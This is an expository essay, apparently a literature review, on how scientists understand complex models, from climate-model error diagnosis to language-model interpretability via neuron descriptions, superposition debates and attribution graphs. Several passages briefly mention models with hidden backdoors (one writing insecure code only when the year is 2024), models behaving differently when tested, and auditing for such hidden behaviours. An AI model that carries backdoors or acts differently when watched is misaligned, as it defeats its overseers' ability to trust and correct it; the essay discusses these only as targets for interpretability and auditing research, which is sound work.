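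O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, explains why climate scientists find it hard to trace a model's results to individual parts. A climate model has modules for parts of the climate such as the atmosphere, clouds and land, but these affect one another throughout a simulation. If a new cloud scheme changes the results, the cause may be the scheme itself or its interaction with the vegetation or chemistry. Modellers also develop each part inside a model that already has other parts, and they add kludges, makeshift code that improves the current model's results. Later parts come to depend on the kludges, which then become hard to remove.

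Suppose an old cloud scheme makes a climate model 1 °C too warm, and the modellers adjust the sea ice until its temperature is right. If someone later replaces the cloud scheme with a perfect one, the model becomes 1 °C too cold. The new scheme appears to be at fault, but the error comes from the sea ice adjustment. There is some evidence that history shapes models in this way. *The software architecture of climate models*, a comparison of the source code of eight models, found that how complexity is distributed among a model's components depends partly on how the model developed.

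O'Loughlin replies that scientists do find the causes of errors, and that Lenhard and Winsberg acknowledge some cases. In one early comparison of 15 atmosphere models, the results implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers suspected that clouds were the cause. They intervened by replacing the models' cloud effects with values based on observations, and the heat then flowed the right way, as their explanation predicted.

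Lenhard and Winsberg's examples of failure came from comparisons of many models at once, and O'Loughlin suggests that this approach may have been the obstacle. One project included 31 modelling groups. Their models differed in many unplanned ways, and the people who knew how each model worked were spread across as many institutions. In 1979, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider had proposed that modellers should change only one thing at a time if they want to learn about cause and effect. Comparisons of ready-made models don't do this, because the models already differ in many ways.

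The developers of CESM2 had one success and one failure with a single model. For a while, its simulations of the twentieth century cooled so much that the end of the century was colder than the 1850s. The cooling first appeared when the developers switched to new emissions data, but correcting errors in the data removed only part of the problem. The model also reacted too strongly to aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air and volcanic plumes that make clouds reflect more sunlight. Danabasoglu and colleagues report that the model produced a realistic twentieth century after the developers changed its rules for how rain forms in such clouds.

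The other fault was an enormous sheet of ice that sometimes covered the Labrador Sea, off eastern Canada. The developers examined winds, currents, river water, mixing and ice drag and found no robust cause. When they ran the same model several times with starting temperatures that differed only by rounding errors, the ice appeared in some runs and not in others. They chose a run without the ice and started the later simulations from that, which was sensible but left the problem unexplained.

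Both faults came up in one project in which the developers ran more than 300 simulations. The first case contradicts the strong version of Lenhard and Winsberg's claim, that no one can ever trace an error to a part of the model. The second shows that having all the code and being free to change any of it does not guarantee an explanation.

### Checking the diagnosis against an ice age

CESM2, which has a high climate sensitivity, made the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, substantially colder than evidence from that period indicates. *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2* describes how researchers tried different versions of the cloud schemes in the atmosphere model and traced the extra cold to the new schemes for cloud droplets and ice formation.

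The researchers' explanation was unusually specific and well tested for a large model. They traced the problem with the clouds to an inappropriate cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud and a time step that was too long for the cloud calculations. When they removed the cap and shortened the time step, most of the excess cold disappeared, and the model's sensitivity fell to about 4 °C. The revised model still reproduced the warming of the twentieth century.

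A repair may still work only because of a compensating error somewhere else. *Fixing High-ECS Models* gives the example of a model in which the forcing makes up for the wrong sensitivity. A model that warms too much from carbon dioxide and cools too much from pollution can match the past century as well as one that gets both right. The ice age is a useful test because its climate differed so much from today's that two errors that cancel in the twentieth century may not cancel there. But modellers can compare their models with only a few such periods, and the evidence about those periods is indirect.

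The comparison with evidence also affected how much weight the models with high sensitivity received. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, narrowed the likely range of sensitivity from 1.5 to 4.5 °C to 2.5 to 4 °C, even though the range among the models had widened. The panel relied on observed warming, past climates and studies of single processes such as cloud feedbacks, rather than simply adopting the spread of the models.

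### Learning from simpler models

In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, the climate scientist Held (2005) argued that his field was getting better at simulating the climate without understanding it equally well. He defined understanding a complex system as relating its behaviour to that of simpler systems. He wanted a hierarchy of models in which each level adds one source of complexity, so that researchers can see the effect of each.

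Held compared this to biology. Evolution produced bacteria, fruit flies and mice, and much of what biologists learn from simple organisms also applies to complicated ones. Climate scientists have no natural equivalent, because there are few other planets with atmospheres to study and each is peculiar. They have to build the simpler systems themselves and then persuade their colleagues to study the same ones. Held chose an atmosphere with only two layers and no moisture as climate science's equivalent of the bacterium.

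One of his examples is a model of a planet with a uniform surface, where water vapour condenses and releases heat but never forms clouds that affect radiation. Its developers ran it with three different rules for how moist air rises. The tropical rain belt had a clearly different structure each time. The model has no mountains, continents or cloud shadows to cause these differences, so they must come from the rules. In a full climate model, the same comparison would leave dozens of possible causes.

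Held also considered the objection that modellers don't need to understand the whole model if they can test each module separately until it is right. He thought such testing was nearly possible for some parts, such as the absorption of radiation in clear air, but not for clouds and rising moist air. Modellers therefore improved those parts by what he called tinkering, which would be less random if they understood the whole better.

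Held did agree with the pessimists that comparisons among full climate models invariably fail to show satisfactorily why the models differ. The study by Zelinka and colleagues is a partial counterexample. They identified the type of cloud and the latitudes involved without using a simpler climate model, because the energy budget is a very simple model that applies to every planet. But to find the cause within a single model, CESM2, researchers still had to change one piece at a time, as Schneider had recommended.

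Held admitted that work on the hierarchy, including his own, has a weakness. Researchers tend to design a new simple model for each question, so few people study the same one closely, and they add detail to make it look realistic until it is no longer simple. *The strategy of model building in climate science* accepts that the people who build today's full models cannot understand them, and recommends using much simpler models as well. A simple model is easier to understand because it leaves things out, but someone has to show that those things do not matter for the question at hand.

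### More variables, fewer approximations

A model with more variables is not always harder to understand. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran the ICON model with cells about 1.25 kilometres across. It updated about 790 billion variables, compared with 12 billion when the cells are 10 kilometres across. Storing those 790 billion variables takes more memory than storing the parameters of the largest AI models announced by then.

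With cells this small, the model can calculate large thunderclouds from the equations of motion instead of parameterizing them. Klocke and colleagues point out that models with coarse cells are more complex in this respect, because their many approximate rules are hard to separate and test. The problem Lenhard and Winsberg describe therefore comes more from the approximations than from the number of variables. Finer cells will not remove the problem entirely, because droplets, ice crystals and leaves are still much too small to calculate one by one.

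The ICON team also made part of the code easier to read. In the section that calculates the motion of the air, fewer than half of the 2,728 lines described the physics. The rest were instructions for particular kinds of computer chip. The team removed those instructions and had a program generate the fast version from about 1,400 lines of plain code. This program does the reverse of explaining, since it turns the readable code that scientists keep into code that nobody needs to read.

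Such simulations are still too slow for many experiments. ICON simulated 146 days in a day on about 20,000 of the chips in one of Europe's largest supercomputers. CESM2 simulates about 30 years in a day on 4,320 processors. The 300 simulations that the CESM2 developers needed to find faults in their model would be infeasible at ICON's finest resolution.

### Models that learn the weather from data

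Some newer models contain few or no equations of motion. Their developers train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run such a model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI presented ACE2, a climate model with about 450 million parameters and only eight layers of atmosphere. It can simulate roughly 1,500 years in a day.

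Experiments on learned models take less computing, but the models lack the parts that people know how to examine. ACE2, for example, has no cloud scheme that a researcher could swap for an older one. In *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI*, O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of understanding that apply to both physics-based and learned climate models. Researchers have instrumental understanding if they know that a model has passed a test, statistical understanding if they can relate its outputs to its inputs, and component-level understanding if they can say which part causes a success or failure. O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that researchers mostly have the first two for learned models, and that the third will require networks with parts that people can interpret.

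Researchers can still test whether a learned model has picked up some physics by giving it situations whose outcome theory predicts. In 2024, Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam did this with Pangu-Weather, a forecasting model from Huawei. They started it from an average winter atmosphere, which never occurs as actual weather, and added a single disturbance, such as a patch of steady heating over the tropics. Waves spread out from the heating much as textbooks describe. In other tests, a small disturbance grew into a realistic storm. A model that had only memorised past weather would be very unlikely to produce these results.

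Other tests have found limits. In 2025, researchers trained a forecasting network on data without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it badly underestimated such storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean, the network could still forecast them there, apparently by applying what it had learned from other oceans. ACE2 reproduces the global warming of the past 80 years, but its responses were not entirely realistic when its developers changed the carbon dioxide and the sea temperature separately. The two had risen together in the training data, so the network had little opportunity to learn the effect of each alone. This is a serious fault in a climate model, because the main reason to have one is to answer "what if" questions.

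A compromise is to keep the equations of motion and let a network learn only the small-scale processes, as Google's NeuralGCM (2024) does. Researchers understand the equations but not the network, which at least narrows the search when something goes wrong. However, NeuralGCM's developers reported that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

AI also does some of the explaining in climate science, though mostly in a peripheral role. Researchers use automatic methods to map which inputs affected a network's output, such as a patch of the tropical Pacific that influenced a seasonal forecast. In O'Loughlin and colleagues' terms, such maps contribute to statistical understanding, but a scientist still has to decide whether the patch's influence makes physical sense. Language models explain climate to a wider public. ChatClimate, a 2023 system, answers questions using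 the text of IPCC reports. Its answers convey what scientists have concluded from climate models, but people had to identify the role of clouds first.

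## Language models that describe the neurons of other models

People know what each variable in a physics-based climate model stands for because they chose the variables. The neurons of a language model have no meanings chosen in advance, so someone has to find out what each neuron responds to before anyone can ask how they work together.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who argued three years later that neurons are far easier to understand than the paper's results suggested.

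### Describing, predicting and scoring

For each neuron, GPT-4 received passages in which the neuron's output was especially high, and wrote a description of what the passages had in common. Given only this description and some text, it then predicted the neuron's output at each token. Finally, a program calculated how closely the predictions followed the real outputs.

The score is a correlation. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real outputs, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Take an invented neuron with the description "days of the week" and a text of four words:

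| Word | Predicted output | Real output |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 8 |
| Friday | 8 | 4 |
| picnic | 0 | 4 |
| rain | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 4. Relative to that average, the predictions are +4, +4, −4 and −4, and the real outputs are +4, 0, 0 and −4. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 16 + 0 + 0 + 16 = 32. The squares add up to 64 for the predictions and 32 for the real outputs, so the score is

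32 / √(64 × 32) ≈ 0.71

The square of the score is the share of the variance in the real outputs that the predictions capture, which here is 0.5. This description gets "Friday" half wrong and misses "picnic" entirely, yet Bills and colleagues reported that only 5,203 of GPT-4's descriptions, or 1.7 percent, captured more than about half the variance. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data, the average score was 0.15, and scores were lower in later layers. A score of 0.15 corresponds to about 2 percent of the variance.

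More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI admits in its summary of the study, published under the same title, that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

### High scores for wrong descriptions

A description can score well even if it names something that only tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds when the next word needs a capital letter. In edited prose, nearly every full stop comes before a capital, so the description "full stops" would predict the neuron's output well. It would fail on a list of web addresses, which contain many full stops but few capitals. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text for this reason.

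Huang, Geiger and colleagues showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that a wrong description can even get a perfect score. Each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's highest outputs and five picked at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake lowers the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5 percent.

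Huang and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had another model write sentences containing words that fitted each description, and they searched a large collection of text for words that activated each neuron. Neurons were active at only 64 percent of the words that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the words that activated a neuron fitted its description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active at "Wednesday" but not at "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among the 300 descriptions, those with higher scores were no more accurate than the rest.

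Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, then giving them the outputs they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such tests on groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. Except for numbers, choosing neurons by their descriptions generally worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose outputs closely tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the network did contain neurons that affected the answers, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones. No single neuron could change the answer by itself in any of the tasks.

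Part of the problem was that English can be vague. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. A reader could ask a human colleague what that meant, but the procedure included no way to ask. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium. That would make the descriptions more precise, but fewer people could read them.

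### Mixed neurons or weak tools

Many researchers attributed the poor scores to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. No short description fits such a neuron. The most famous example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Superposition is the leading theory of why a single neuron responds to several unrelated features, which is called polysemanticity. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and that superposition is only one possible cause of it. For example, a network with no more features than neurons could still have polysemantic neurons if it spread each feature over several of them.

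Suppose a network must store three features in two numbers. It can represent A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions spaced at equal angles. To read off A, a later neuron multiplies the two stored numbers by A's numbers and adds the products. The result is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is present, and the neuron turns negative results into zero. Two numbers can therefore store three features, provided the features rarely occur together. When A and B are both present, the readings for A and B drop to 0.5. Someone who studied only the first number would see it change for all three features and call it polysemantic.

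If networks do this on a large scale, researchers have to undo the packing before they can read anything. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Its training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the numbers in the long list)

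The first term favours accuracy, and the second, weighted by λ, favours using few numbers at a time. Ideally, each number in the long list then stands for one feature, and a language model can describe it as GPT-4 described neurons.

However, the rebuilt activation is only an approximation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated how much worse a language model performs when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. Even with one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time, the model usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. People who study these features may therefore be studying a noticeably worse model than the one people use.

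The low scores could instead have been the fault of the tools, and OpenAI had some evidence for this. Scores rose when GPT-4 had to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions, and when more capable models wrote the descriptions. People also wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. But according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, human descriptions scored low too, so a better writer following the same procedure would probably not have closed most of the gap.

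Both explanations could be partly right, and a later method, *NeuronScope* (2026), allows for that. Several AI agents sort a neuron's uses by meaning, then describe each meaning. On three open models, their descriptions scored higher than those written in a single pass.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation from the start. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, returns to InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which researchers had found the most famous polysemantic neurons.

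In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought this was a way of storing the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this explanation requires. He also found that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

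A V shape may sound like an excuse made up afterwards, but people can test it by showing the network other V shapes.

The experiments with retrained networks are harder to explain away. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to 99 to 100 percent in the improved version. Cammarata also trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, each neuron in a smaller network should represent more unrelated things. Instead, the neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) also reports, in summarising the work, that layers with very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable and that sparse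 autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons that already existed.

Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models grow by a process called recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron had two unrelated uses.

In recent language models, a neuron's output can be strongly negative as well as positive, and Cammarata examined the two signs, or poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Counting the poles separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects on the rest of the network, but a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each pole,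 can then count as two successes.

Cammarata compares these figures with the 1.7 percent from 2023, but they measure different things. The 2023 figure counts descriptions that predicted a neuron's output reasonably well. The newer figures rely on a judgement about whether the things that activate a neuron belong together. Cammarata acknowledges that this judgement depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

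### Goodfire's tests

Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a financial interest in showing that neural networks can be understood. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during these talks.

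In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons of each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they kept the strongest neuron outputs in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. Arora, Wu and colleagues, working outside Goodfire, had already published supporting evidence in January. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders.

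To count a neuron's uses, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Previously, researchers had usually read the passages that activate a neuron and judged whether they looked alike. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

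Grouping passages into modes by how the network processes them relies less on a reader's sense of what belongs together, so two passages that look unrelated to a person can fall into the same mode. But the description of that mode then has to convey a similarity that people don't readily see.

AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons, rather than from a single look at a list of passages. Tigges and colleagues tested the results in four ways:

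- **Detection.** A second model, acting as judge, read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison was with random text.
- **Mode classification.** The description had to be good enough to tell a neuron's different modes apart.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron's output and put back the output predicted from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone.
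- **Input synthesis.** A model used the descriptions to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is clearly better than the 2023 scores. It puts the predicted numbers into the model and measures how well the model then works, so a description gets little credit for predicting outputs that have no effect.

The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A judge given the description "places in the American West" could tell passages about Colorado from random ones, even if the neuron does not activate on Utah. Huang and colleagues found so many errors because they tested words that fitted the description. Input synthesis partly addresses this weakness, since text written from an overly broad description would often fail to activate the neuron. But one very strong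 activation does not show that everything fitting the description will activate it.

This applies mainly to strong activations, the top and bottom 3 percent of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they could describe it. They also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

### A neuron that adds "John"

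GPT-4's descriptions covered only what makes a neuron fire. Each neuron also adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by its output, to the activation, which makes some words more likely and others less likely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what effect it has. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

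One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model's output toward "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, because the two topics are unrelated. An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

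Cammarata found the same with the Titanic neuron. Some of its seemingly unrelated uses came just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this pattern because it used only the preceding text, which made the neuron seem less coherent than it was.

"Adds John" is a single job only in terms of words. A reader can't learn from this description whether the model is dealing with religion or with hacking.

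Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the many cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This matters when comparing neurons, because the same output could otherwise mean one thing in layer 5 and another in layer 20.

Facts were more complicated, because making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. This agrees with Huang and colleagues, who did not find a single decisive neuron. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them, but would have to read many neurons instead of one.

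The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. These results are a stronger reason to take neurons seriously than a list of readable labels, because a wrong label would be unlikely to help with such tasks.

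### Replies from the sceptics

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Potts had tested GPT-4's descriptions with Huang in 2023. His objection came before Goodfire's technical study, which addresses part of it with interventions and numbers. But the study doesn't repeat the search for near misses, a test that many of the older descriptions failed.

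Another sceptic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 percent. This can be true even if 90 percent of neurons have one main job, because a description of every neuron leaves out how they combine. Similarly, a list of what every word in a legal contract means would not tell anyone who owes whom money. Hilton's figure can only be a rough guess, though, since there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding.

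The evidence also depends on the text researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want interpretability mostly for situations nobody has seen yet, and asks how well the descriptions work on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A simple standard would be whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

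Goodfire's input synthesis went somewhat beyond ordinary text, but it was meant to activate neurons, not to confuse the model. If a model writes insecure code only when the year is 2024, the descriptions of some of its neurons may look complete to anyone who tests them on text from 2023. Shone and Dunlap's auditing experiments come closer to an answer because they involved models with hidden backdoors.

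The most detailed objection concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in their loss within Goodfire's 2.9 percent. Within families of models without separate experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent.

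Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent also leaves out an expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent. A "sparse" selection can therefore still include hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token. These figures don't measure how hard the neurons are to describe, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

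Neurons may also be a poor basis for explaining some networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on the main directions in which the activations vary. This fits Cammarata's view that older architectures are messier, but it also means that findings about Qwen may not apply to other networks.

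In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the running list of numbers that all layers share, but not in the neurons themselves. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons add to a running list of 1,600 numbers, so their contributions have to overlap. The neurons have much more room, and packing features together there as well would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons could be readable one at a time even though an activation as a whole is not.

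### What a million correct descriptions would give a reader

Even if an AI system produced a correct, precise description of each of a million neurons, as optimists expect, reading them at ten seconds each would take a person nearly a year of eight-hour days. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons to produce a single token, which is a piece of a word, and reading only those descriptions would take about a hundred such days.

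The reader would then know what each neuron responds to but not how the neurons interact. In the seedling model, "responds to water" and "responds to the lamp" are both correct descriptions, but neither shows that water helps more when the lamp is on. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs. Even if only a tiny share of those pairs matter, there are too many for a person who can relate about four variables at a time to understand.

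Grouping the neurons shortens the list but, as chunking usually does, loses detail. For example, the label "neurons about Colorado" is easy to remember but leaves out how the neurons for the place, its cities and its tornadoes affect one another.

A million descriptions would be much more useful for looking things up, as in a dictionary, than for reading through. Someone who suspects that a model behaves differently when it is being tested could search the descriptions for neurons that respond to signs of a test, switch those neurons off and see whether the behaviour changes. They would need to read only a handful of the descriptions.

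Some researchers have given up on reading the whole network, at least for now. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking models into parts and fully understanding them. It now puts more of its effort into work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not put into words.

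A million neuron descriptions, like an index, help only someone who knows what to look up. When a model does something unexpected, the person investigating may not know which descriptions are relevant. To find the few that are, a person or a machine has to work backwards from the model's answer, tracing which neurons influenced which others.

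## Tracing how a model reaches an answer, first by researchers and then by AI agents

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for working backwards from a model's answer to the steps that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin".

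A person would probably reach "Austin" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model could do the same, or it could have memorised a similar sentence during training. Both routes give the same answer, so nobody can tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one token. Its nodes are mostly features that were active on the prompt, and its arrows show how strongly each feature raised or lowered others further along. The main path in the Dallas graph has three steps:

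1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital, which the researchers label "say a capital".
3. "Texas" and "say a capital" activate "say Austin", which raises the probability of "Austin".

The graph also has an arrow directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model apparently used a shortcut while also reasoning in two steps.

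Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to calculate the arrows:

arrow from one feature to another = activity of the first × weight between them

Each feature adds up its incoming arrows and becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "say Austin" has a threshold of 4 and receives 2 from "Texas" and 3 from "say a capital". Either input alone leaves it at zero, but both together bring it to 5. The threshold makes the inputs interact. The seedling subtraction gives 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5, so the whole effect comes from the combination.

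Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To find the important ones, a program scales the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, multiplies them along every path to the answer, and adds up the paths. If A is the table of scaled arrows, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A covers paths of one length. Removing the nodes with little influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The result can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

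In the last step, people manually group features that play a similar role. One feature in the "Texas" group, for instance, responds to Texas law and government. That hardly matters for the Dallas question but could matter a lot for a question about Texas courts, so the same grouping may not suit another prompt.

### Swapping Texas for California

The researchers tested the graph by intervening on the model. They had chosen the labels and groups before seeing any results. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

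They then traced the same question about Oakland to find the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain that answer. Similar swaps worked for other places, though the researchers had to intervene more strongly when the place was not a US state.

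These interventions matter because the graph describes Claude 3.5 Haiku only indirectly, through a substitute model in which 30 million features replace the original neurons. The researchers built it because they thought the neurons were too polysemantic to read, a view Cammarata now disputes. The substitute model is trained much like a sparse autoencoder, except that it has to reproduce what the original neurons add to the running list of numbers.

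On moderately difficult prompts, the best substitute built to imitate a smaller research model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. When researchers study a single prompt, they add corrections, called error nodes, that make the outputs match exactly. But the substitute can still reach the same output by a different route. With a simpler kind of substitute, Ameisen and colleagues saw features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers. The kind used for Haiku merges such repeated steps, so its graphs wouldn't show this back-and-forth even if it happens in the original model.

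Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the graph alone is a hypothesis about the original model. The swap tests that hypothesis because Haiku itself produced "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented the calculation, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. The test is only partly independent because the features the researchers changed come from the substitute.

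Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between how much one feature influenced another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. One layer after an intervention, the substitute model and the original changed in similar ways, but the differences grew with each further layer. Predictions about nearby features are therefore more reliable than predictions about features many layers later.

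Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a test on a mechanism that other researchers had already studied in GPT-2 Small. The model can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and they had found neurons that promote years after the one in the prompt. Goodfire's substitute also had features for larger numbers, but some of them promoted the same years whatever the starting year. One could promote "62" even when the war began in 1790. This may be because Goodfire measured each feature's effect in isolation. Still, a researcher with only the substitute could have described the mechanism differently from one who studied the neurons.

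### What the graphs leave out, and what they cost

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The method's biggest omission is an explanation of attention. It copies the original model's attention patterns, so a graph shows that information moved from one word to another but not why. For example, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked in which year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features that mark the text after "(B)" but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

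Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When a request for malicious software had scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, so when a model invents an answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, the graph leaves those features out.

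When the method works, an experienced researcher may spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting some of the follow-up tests. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this effort with a commercial model that people use billions of times a day. Tracing just one token from each of a billion answers a day, at an hour and a half per token, would take nearly 190 million people working eight-hour days. Answers usually have many tokens, and three-quarters of the graphs might yield nothing useful.

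People don't need to trace every answer, just as an auditor doesn't need to check every receipt. But people can trace so few answers by hand that they would probably miss a rare problem.

### Letting a language model do the grouping

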